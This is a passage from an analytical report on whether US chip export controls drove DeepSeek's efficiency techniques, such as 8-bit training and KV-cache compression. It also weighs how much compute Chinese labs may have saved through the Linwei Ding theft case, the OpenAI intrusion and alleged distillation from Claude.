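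A router may send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves other chips idle. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different solution. DeepSeek's engineers add a small adjustment to each expert's score, lower it after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens, and raise it when the expert received too few. The adjustment affects the choice of experts but not the weight of their output.

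The design reduces arithmetic but increases the data that chips must exchange. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data often had to travel to another server and back. In V3, these transfers took about as long as the calculations.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the October 2022 rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the eight chips within a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed at very precise arithmetic, which matters little for AI. A slower network, InfiniBand, carries data between servers.

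To keep the chips busy, the engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while another is in transit, and they assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to communication. If calculation slows in proportion to the units lost, it takes 18% longer, but nearly all the communication happens at the same time. A step that was split evenly between calculation and communication then takes about 1.18 units of time instead of 2, so the chip does up to 1.7 times as much work in the same period.

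They also sent each token to at most four servers. A token's data crosses InfiniBand once for each server it visits, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside that server. Without the limit, a token sent to eight experts on eight servers would need eight InfiniBand transfers instead of at most four.

Zhao and colleagues present all of this as a response to the H800's limits, but their numbers support only part of that account. The US rules led Nvidia to slow NVLink, not InfiniBand, while the four-server limit reduces InfiniBand traffic by relying more on NVLink. In each direction, the H800's NVLink is about four times as fast as its InfiniBand connection. With the H100's full NVLink speed, the ratio would be about nine, so a lab with H100s and the same InfiniBand network would have had the same bottleneck between servers and found the limit at least as useful. DeepSeek also had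 spare NVLink capacity. Its engineers calculated that they could have sent each token to 13 experts instead of eight with the same communication overhead.

The slower NVLink that resulted from the controls had a clearer effect on tensor parallelism, a common method in which several chips share the calculations for a single layer and combine their results each time. DeepSeek avoided it in training because it was inefficient on the H800. Without it, each chip has to hold more of the model's working data, so the engineers saved memory in other ways. For example, they recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the parameters in the server's ordinary memory.

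The controls also seem to have limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. The company designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but attached just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has dropped its limit on how many servers a token can reach. Its engineers redesigned how they divide the model among chips, and now split the experts into small groups so that one group can calculate while the next receives its data. This overlap made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as on strong versions without it. The company advises chipmakers against continually adding bandwidth, because one gigabyte per second is enough to support about 6 trillion operations per second in its largest model. Techniques for coping with slow links have therefore remained useful to DeepSeek, even though the US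 government stopped using interconnect speed to decide which chips to restrict in 2023.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Labs have usually trained language models with numbers stored in 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers, a chip can in theory do twice as many operations per second, and the numbers take half the memory. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so engineers rescale the values to fit. If they rescale a large table by its biggest entry, one extreme value pushes the others towards zero.

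DeepSeek instead rescales values in small groups, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. An extreme value then harms only its own group. The chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To correct for this, the engineers moved the running total into a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

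In tests on two smaller models, the loss differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek then used the method for most of V3's heavy arithmetic, keeping higher precision for sensitive parts such as the attention mechanism.

The controls did not create the problem that this technique solves. Nvidia did not slow the H800's 8-bit arithmetic, and the precision weakness affects the whole Hopper generation, including the H100. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and its next generation of chips, Blackwell, rescales small groups of numbers in hardware. Any lab would like to double the speed of its chips, but DeepSeek may have had more reason to do the difficult engineering because it couldn't simply buy more. Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model that was trained this way.

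The tests also show that DeepSeek had a fair amount of compute for experiments. In the larger test, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor on about a trillion tokens. One such run takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, based on Zhao and colleagues' figures, so an 8-bit run and a 16-bit run together would take about 8% as much compute as V3's pretraining. A lab with a severe shortage could not easily use that much compute to check one technique. DeepSeek's shortage was closer to the moderate kind that, in theory, encourages efficiency research.

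### Compressing the model's memory of a conversation

To generate each new token, a model uses numbers called keys and values from every earlier token in every layer. It stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, the cache can fill much of a chip's memory, and reading it may take longer than the calculations.

V3's attention mechanism has 128 parallel parts, or heads, in each layer, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Storing them all in full would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer. With multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, the model learns to compress them into 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. It stores another 64 numbers for the token's position, which brings the total to 576, about one fifty-seventh of the full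 amount. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, or about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

MLA still keeps a separate entry for every token. In V4, DeepSeek also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. In some layers, which use compressed sparse attention, a quick scoring step picks the merged entries most relevant to the current token, and the model reads only those. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read every entry. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because those usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per new token and 10% of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needs.

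DeepSeek reduced the cache further in September 2026 with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model shares cache entries between layers and stores them in 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of that of V4's smaller version. A million tokens would take 0.89 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes at V3's rate. The model also does less computation when it reads a prompt, because most prompt tokens pass fully through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

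DeepSeek says it made these changes because of the cost of serving AI agents, which work on long tasks and read much more than they write. Every lab that serves agents has this cost. MLA also didn't make up for memory the controls had removed, because the H800 had no special shortage of it. But a lab that can't add chips has a stronger reason to fit more users onto each one, and DeepSeek's trouble meeting demand for R1 shows it had this problem by early 2025. That surge in demand can't have caused MLA, which came eight months earlier.

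Faster serving also helps with research. Zhao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers, so how fast it writes can limit how quickly it learns. A technique for serving users faster therefore saves training compute too, and a stolen technique would also help with both.

### Ideas from other people's papers

DeepSeek also took methods from published research. V3 learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one, an idea DeepSeek credits to Gloeckle and others. When the model generates text, a small extra module can guess the second token, which the main model then checks. The guesses are right 80% to 90% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues report that the method makes text generation 1.8 times as fast.

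V4 uses the optimizer Muon, which Jordan and others published in 2024. An optimizer decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Muon evens out the change across directions, so that a few strong patterns in the batch don't dominate it. DeepSeek adopted Muon because models learned faster and training was more stable with it. V4 also uses a small change to the attention mechanism, for which DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication, among others. V4.1-Flash's method of reading prompts with half the layers builds on YOCO, a design from 2024.

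DeepSeek took most of the pretraining innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3 from papers published outside the company. It had developed five of the 17 itself, and Barnett warns that this share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. DeepSeek still had to combine the methods and make them work at scale.

A chip shortage may have affected what DeepSeek looked for in those papers. But the ideas were available to everyone, and labs with enough chips also want faster training.

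### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known figure is its estimate that training V3 cost $5.576 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
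| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek said its cost total excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1-series models, and the total doesn't include the cost of developing that model.

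DeepSeek's breakdown of its training cost includes post-training, though this is a tiny part of the total. Some accounts misdescribe what the figure leaves out. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, for example, describes it as the cost of the final pretraining run alone.

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, relied on anonymous sources to estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That sum is nearly 300 times V3's training cost, but a company can use its servers for years and for many purposes, while training V3 occupied some of them for less than two months.

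A fairer comparison would use all the compute used to develop V3. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 12% to 23% of R&D compute spending at Zhipu AI and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share were in the same range and V3 had been its only final run, its R&D compute would have cost $25 million to $45 million at the same rental price. This estimate is rough because labs differ in how much they experiment.

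The $5.6 million is therefore closer to what a rival with similar data and skills would pay to repeat V3 than to what DeepSeek paid to develop it. The rival could read which methods worked and skip most of the search for them. The figure is still evidence of efficient training, but it doesn't show that a lab with $5.6 million and no other resources could have produced the model.

### What the heads of Chinese labs say about compute

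In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money. In an interview that CSIS also cites, he said that Chinese companies must use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this difference to training on H800s instead of H100s.

That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek's engineering reports. The H800 does calculations for AI training about as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek ran nearly all the communication between chips at the same time as the calculations. Slower links could hardly have doubled or quadrupled the compute it needed. A gap in training methods and data would better explain a difference that large. If that is what Liang meant, Chinese labs lacked algorithmic efficiency, and learning everything the best US labs knew would have helped them as much as having two to four times the compute.

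Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, has estimated that US labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He has also said that serving users leaves Chinese labs too little compute for research. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

All three have an interest in saying that chips are scarce. Chinese labs would benefit from looser controls, and a lab can blame a chip shortage for disappointing results. Lin may also have wanted a larger share of Alibaba's chips for his own team. But a company usually has reason to tell customers and investors that it is catching up, so these admissions of weakness deserve some weight. Liang said at the time that he had no short-term plans to raise money, so he had little need to explain himself to investors. Their agreement is good evidence that chips were scarce, but it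 doesn't show which techniques their labs would have developed with more chips.

Lin's complaint about serving users helps explain why DeepSeek works so hard on the KV cache. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and needs 80 of them to serve its users. A technique that halves the compute needed for serving frees 40 chips, which triples the number available for research from 20 to 60. If another lab splits its 100 chips equally between serving and research, the same technique frees 25 and raises its research chips by half, from 50 to 75. This assumes that neither lab uses the freed chips to take on more users. Where serving crowds out research, a technique that reduces the compute needed for serving can be worth more to the lab with the tighter shortage, whether the lab invents it or steals it.

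### Whether the controls caused the savings

Angela Zhang, a professor at the Gould School of Law, argues that China's efficiency gains are "a direct response" to US restrictions, which unintentionally encouraged innovation by limiting access to chips. Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS, agrees that Chinese firms prioritized efficiency, especially methods suited to the H800, because this was their most attractive line of research. But he rejects the conclusion that the controls helped China.

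Allen first objects that every leading lab pursues efficiency. He thinks DeepSeek's improvements continued the industry's existing trend rather than accelerating it. High-Flyer had also specialised in fast computing before the controls existed, because a trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals. By mid-2022 it had spent about $180 million on two data centres, and DeepSeek inherited its A100 chips and skills.

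Given this history, DeepSeek's engineers would probably have worked on efficiency anyway, which weakens Zhang's case. The controls may still have changed which problems they worked on. According to CSIS, US firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations and kept them secret, while others were new, but CSIS doesn't say which. If labs with plenty of chips found some of the same methods, a shortage wasn't necessary for finding those methods.

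Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek provide a further check by comparing V3 with two models from the same period, both made by much larger companies.

| Model | Developer | KV cache per token | Training operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 70 kilobytes | 250 billion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 328 kilobytes | 394 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 516 kilobytes | 2,448 billion |

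The last column shows compute per token, not the compute needed to reach the same performance, so V3's training was not necessarily ten times as efficient as Llama's. The Qwen and Llama models use all their parameters for every token and shrink the cache by an older method in which several attention heads share keys and values.

Alibaba faced the same US rules as DeepSeek but chose a more conventional design for this model, so the controls alone can't explain V3. Alibaba may have felt the shortage less, since Zhao and colleagues list it among the companies with training clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. A small company has reason to economise wherever it is based, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from that of DeepSeek's size. Differences in the teams' skill and taste may also have mattered.

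Allen also objects that Zhang doesn't ask how much further China would have got with unrestricted chips. DeepSeek's engineers had to spend time working around slower links between chips and finding ways to train without tensor parallelism. With H100s, they could have spent some of that time on other problems. The workarounds recovered part of the performance lost with the H800 and gave DeepSeek no advantage over a lab with better chips.

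DeepSeek's recent work also suggests that it would benefit from more compute. The company states that it post-trained V4.1-Flash by building more training tasks and gradually increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, which takes compute, without using new algorithms. It reports that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. V4.1-Flash is meant to be small and cheap, so this gap is partly a choice, but size still matters even with efficient design.

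His third point is that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so chips that didn't go to China went mostly to US companies. This is relevant to the size of the US lead but not to what caused DeepSeek's inventions.

On the available evidence, the controls directly caused a few adaptations to the H800 and probably made DeepSeek more interested in several larger savings. Zhang's claim holds for the adaptations. The costs that all AI labs face are enough to explain MLA and 8-bit training, and nobody can say how much the chip shortage added. Allen has the stronger case on whether DeepSeek would have done better with more chips, though he too is reasoning about a situation that didn't occur.

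The evidence also comes almost entirely from DeepSeek, which publishes unusually detailed technical reports. The Qwen comparison suggests that DeepSeek's decisions may not be typical of Chinese labs.

### What US labs gain from DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek's openness lets US labs use its discoveries without stealing them. Researchers at US universities have reproduced some of the V3 and R1 results, and CSIS reported in early 2025 that US firms were already applying DeepSeek's techniques. DeepSeek has also released much of its underlying code for Nvidia chips, including its tools for 8-bit arithmetic and for communication between chips.

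Some of the techniques should work better on the restricted chips that US labs can buy. Link speed limits how fast a mixture-of-experts model can generate text on a network like DeepSeek's. Zhao and colleagues calculate that exchanging data between experts takes at least 121 microseconds for each step, which limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 chips by fast links, each exchange would take less than 7 microseconds and the limit would rise to about 1,200 tokens per second. These are theoretical maximums that assume almost no other delays, and Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the GB200 figure.

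Blackwell chips similarly avoid much of the extra work that 8-bit training required on the H800, because they can rescale small groups of numbers themselves. The workarounds for slow NVLink, which are the techniques that the controls most clearly caused, are the least useful to US labs because those labs never had the problem.

Once US labs adopt a published technique that helps both sides equally, DeepSeek loses the relative gain from inventing it. DeepSeek still has a better model than before and can serve more users with the chips it has.

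It is hard to tell how far this has happened, because CSIS does not name the US firms or the techniques they adopted, and the leading US labs publish too little about their models for outsiders to check. Some of these labs may already have had equivalent methods, in which case DeepSeek's papers would have given them nothing new and DeepSeek would have kept its gains in relative efficiency.

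## What has been taken from US labs, and how much compute it saved

The leading US labs publish much less than DeepSeek, so a Chinese lab that wants their methods has to rediscover them or get them some other way. The public record of what people have taken from US labs is short. The case with the strongest evidence is about chips and data centres, and the allegations most relevant to Chinese models are about copied answers.

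| What left the US company | Who took it | How firmly established | Known effect on a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google documents on AI chips and data centres | Linwei Ding, an employee | Jury verdict of theft, under appeal | None |
| OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology | An unidentified hacker | Press report | None |
| Answers from Anthropic's Claude models | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Anthropic | Accusation by a competitor | Plausible but unmeasured |
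| Answers from OpenAI and Google models | DeepSeek, judging by its models' choice of words | Speculation | Unknown |

### The files Linwei Ding copied from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centres run AI work efficiently. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to government figures reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

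The original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists specifications for two versions of the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs. It also lists specifications for Google's GPU systems, which use the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, and for the software that distributes work among the chips. The department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (February 2025) expanded the list to seven categories, including a network card that Google designed. None of the seven covers how Google designs its models, prepares its data or chooses its training methods.

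While still at Google, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer based on Google's technology. A Zhisuan document he circulated said the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft verdicts in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his view that there was "overwhelming evidence" Ding had meant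 to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

In August Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage. He saw no sign that Ding had intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that Ding had decided by late 2023 to make money from the government, months after copying the files covered by the theft charges.

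On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

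The US State Department went further than the court in October 2026, when it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. However, the 2024 indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

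The verdicts still in force establish that one employee stole Google's secrets for his own start-up. They don't connect the theft to the Chinese state or to any of the labs that make China's leading models.

### Whether the files would help a lab without Google's hardware

Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers replied that Google had already described some of the information in patents and that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the files. In Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), one of the lawyers compares the information to a single piece of a complex puzzle and argues that the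 value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure.

Both sides are partly right, because the files covered different things. The TPU designs would be of little use to a lab that buys its chips. A Chinese chip company could learn from them, but it would still need a factory able to make the chips. According to Anthropic, China's chipmakers have no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and can't make fast memory for AI chips at scale.

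The GPU specifications and the software for distributing work across chips could be more useful. Suppose the chips in a large cluster spend 30% of their time on useful calculations, and better software raises this to 40%. The lab then gets a third more work from the same chips, much as if it had stolen an algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.33. But a lab such as DeepSeek, which has written its own software to keep its H800s busy, would probably gain less than a newcomer.

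Ding's plans also depended on hardware that the controls restricted. In February 2023 he and Rongshu's chairman discussed buying a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia A100s or H100s, according to The Wire China. The US had restricted sales of both to China since the previous October. The shortage probably made this part of the theft less valuable, because knowing how to run ten thousand chips as one machine helps a company much less if it can't get that many.

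Ding copied nearly 600 documents between May and July 2022, including 55 of the 105 that prosecutors called trade secrets. The first chip controls came three months later, so the shortage did not prompt him to start. The controls may later have made his pitch more attractive to Chinese investors. He promised them a platform adapted to conditions in China, and in late 2023 he told a Shanghai talent programme that he would help the country reach an international level of computing infrastructure.

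After one of Ding's interviews, a recruiter relayed the view that Google's in-house systems were so highly integrated that its employees might adapt poorly elsewhere. The investment firm Sinovation Ventures declined to fund his project because the pitch lacked technical detail. These judgements were about Ding and his pitch, not the documents, but a company trying to use Google's specifications on other hardware would also have to adapt them to a different system.

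We can't tell from the case how much compute the files might have saved, because nobody seems to have used them. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone, but they said a demonstration video he shared with MiraclePlus showed Google's technology. In their sentencing memorandum, his lawyers cite the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

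### The intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system

The break-in at OpenAI in early 2023 came closer to algorithmic secrets. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

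Discussions of this kind could include what a lab short of chips would most like to know, such as which experiments failed or which method worked in a large model. The incident is evidence that outsiders could access them. But the report doesn't identify the techniques the hacker learned about, and nothing public shows that the information reached a Chinese lab or saved it any compute.

### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

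There is hardly any public evidence that a stolen algorithmic secret has improved a Chinese model, and neither Ding's theft nor the OpenAI intrusion provides any. This could mean that such thefts are rare, that they seldom help, or that outsiders don't hear about them.

Ding's case shows how easily a theft can go unnoticed, since Google might never have caught him if he hadn't presented his start-up publicly. Google's security staff questioned him in December 2023 about a recent batch of uploads. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case without knowing that he had copied hundreds of documents earlier. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented his start-up in Beijing, and only then found the earlier copies.

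Employees can take some knowledge with them without copying any files. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his engineers about Google's internal library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Whether or not he was right about the law, sharing knowledge in conversation is much harder to trace than uploading files.

A stolen technique is also hard to recognise in a finished model, because a lab may have found the same method independently. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and before the full method was public. The team's version scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with 90.2% for the original, and may have used about half the training compute. If a secretive company had done the same,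 outsiders might well have suspected theft.

Suppose Chinese labs had successfully used stolen techniques five times, and each case had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so finding no cases would do little to rule out several. Glitz and Meyersson could measure the benefits of East German espionage because the informants' reports survived in archives now open to researchers. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved has comparable records for AI.

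The lack of cases is a modest reason to think that theft of training methods has mattered less than other workarounds, since US companies and officials who want tighter rules have a motive to publicise any theft they can prove. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic names two workarounds that have kept Chinese labs close to US ones: obtaining restricted chips and gaining illicit access to US models, both to copy their outputs and to use them as research tools. It does not list stolen training methods. But a company may also prefer not to admit that its own secrets leaked, which weakens this evidence.

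### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three leading Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, or training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, according to Epoch AI. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have had about 100 billion tokens of training data. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

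In May, Anthropic repeated the general accusation that Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers systematically, which it calls industrial espionage. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned the practice.

According to Lin, Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. The denial leaves open whether Moonshot collected answers from Claude for other models. Even proof that a lab collected such answers would not show how much they improved its models.

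Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it would gain if its customers distrusted cheaper Chinese models and if the US government restricted those companies further. But it also has records of who used its service, which outsiders lack, so it can count exchanges directly. Its claim that distillation produces near-frontier models at a fraction of the cost, however, is a judgement about what happened inside other companies.

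Some support comes from China, although Anthropic relays it. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data. Neither remark shows how much any particular model gained.

Other analysts have looked for signs of distillation in the words that models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek. AI-written text is now common on the web, so a lab's model could also pick up another model's word choices without the lab intending to copy it.

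The legal position is less settled than in Ding's case. A jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, while Anthropic is still asking Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal. Distillation itself is ordinary practice, and DeepSeek and US companies have used it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about whose model a lab may copy and how it gets access.

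### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest public example comes from DeepSeek's release of R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the results with the pretraining compute that similar scores would otherwise require. It found that distillation cut the compute needed severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems.

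The training step itself takes very little compute. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, some 5,000 times as much. But the distilled models started from models that Alibaba had already pretrained, and a lab without a good base model would have to pretrain one or use somebody else's.

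Generating the answers also takes little compute compared with training the stronger model. Generating 100 billion tokens with a model of R1's size would take about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 0.2% of R1's training compute. A lab that distils from Claude therefore benefits mainly from the training and research Anthropic has already done to make the answers good, and only a little from using Anthropic's chips to generate them.

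MATH and GPQA Diamond give such different results that Epoch AI doubts either measures a model's overall ability well. It looks for broader evidence in Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. For models of equal size, a sixth of the tokens means roughly a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training process, so it reduced compute by at most a factor of six.

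OpenAI's "mini" models provide a rougher check. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons. The mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, though. Smaller models also use less compute per answer, which would help a Chinese lab that struggles to serve its users.

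From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. The measurements aren't directly comparable, since one is in tokens and another is in parameters. None of them comes from a Chinese lab distilling a US model, so they don't show how much the accused companies gained.

Suppose a US model took 100 units of compute and a Chinese lab has 10. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, the lab can build a model that would otherwise take 40 units. Even with distillation, it would need 25 units to match the US model. The US lab can't do the same for its best model because it has no stronger one to copy. Unlike a published technique, which both labs can use, distillation therefore narrows the gap between them.

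### What limits the saving

Smaller models copy less of a stronger model's abilities. Among DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen, the smaller ones score lower on AIME, a US mathematics contest for school students. The size given for R1 counts only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
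| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Testing only on MATH would make it look as if distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability. Distilled models can also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse on others, particularly on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

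Anthropic claims that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, which would mean that tighter chip controls also weaken distillation, but it doesn't say what the minimum is. The training step alone can't explain such a minimum, because eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do the 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in about three days. However, a lab also needs a base model large enough to learn what the stronger model can do, and pretraining one takes far more compute. Controls could limit distillation by limiting the size of the base model a lab can pretrain, although the lab could instead start from a model that another company has released.

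Reinforcement learning takes compute too. Lambert argues that a lab can't get strong reasoning in many settings just by copying answers. It usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires building tasks and running the model many times. DeepSeek's use of more reinforcement learning to improve V4.1-Flash is consistent with this. Copied answers can give a model a better starting point and reduce wasted attempts, but the lab still has to do the rest of the training on its own chips.

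Distillation also depends on what US companies choose to sell. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners. If the leading labs restrict their best models to internal use or trusted customers, rivals can distil only from the weaker models still on sale.

### Stolen outputs and stolen techniques

A lab can reuse a stolen technique on later models, whereas distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, requires a new set of answers for each model. Suppose a lab plans three models that would take 10, 30 and 90 units of compute without any help. A stolen technique that doubles efficiency would save 5, 15 and 45 units, or 65 in total. If distillation instead cut the compute needed for each model by a factor of four, it would save 7.5, 22.5 and 67.5 units, or 97.5 in total.

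If the lab loses access after the first model, distillation saves only 7.5 units. If it loses access after the second, distillation saves 30, less than half of what the technique saves. A US company can limit distillation by closing accounts or withholding its next model, but it can't take back a training method that a rival has learned. If the lab would have found the method itself before training the second model, however, stealing it saves only 5 units plus the compute the search would have used.

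Distillation also stops being useful once the model being trained nears the level of the model that supplies the answers, so on its own it is a poor way to take the lead. A lab that steals a technique, however, can combine it with its own discoveries and, with enough chips, build a better model than the victim's.

In other ways, outputs are easier to use. A lab can train on text from Claude regardless of which chips Anthropic used to produce it, and it doesn't have to adapt a method to its own hardware or scale. The lab still has to check that the text improves its model.

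Copied answers also save the compute a lab would have used to develop equally good training data, so a chip shortage should make them more attractive. But they lose much of their value if the shortage becomes so severe that the lab can't train a capable base model or do enough reinforcement learning.

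## How the US–China gap moved as chip access changed

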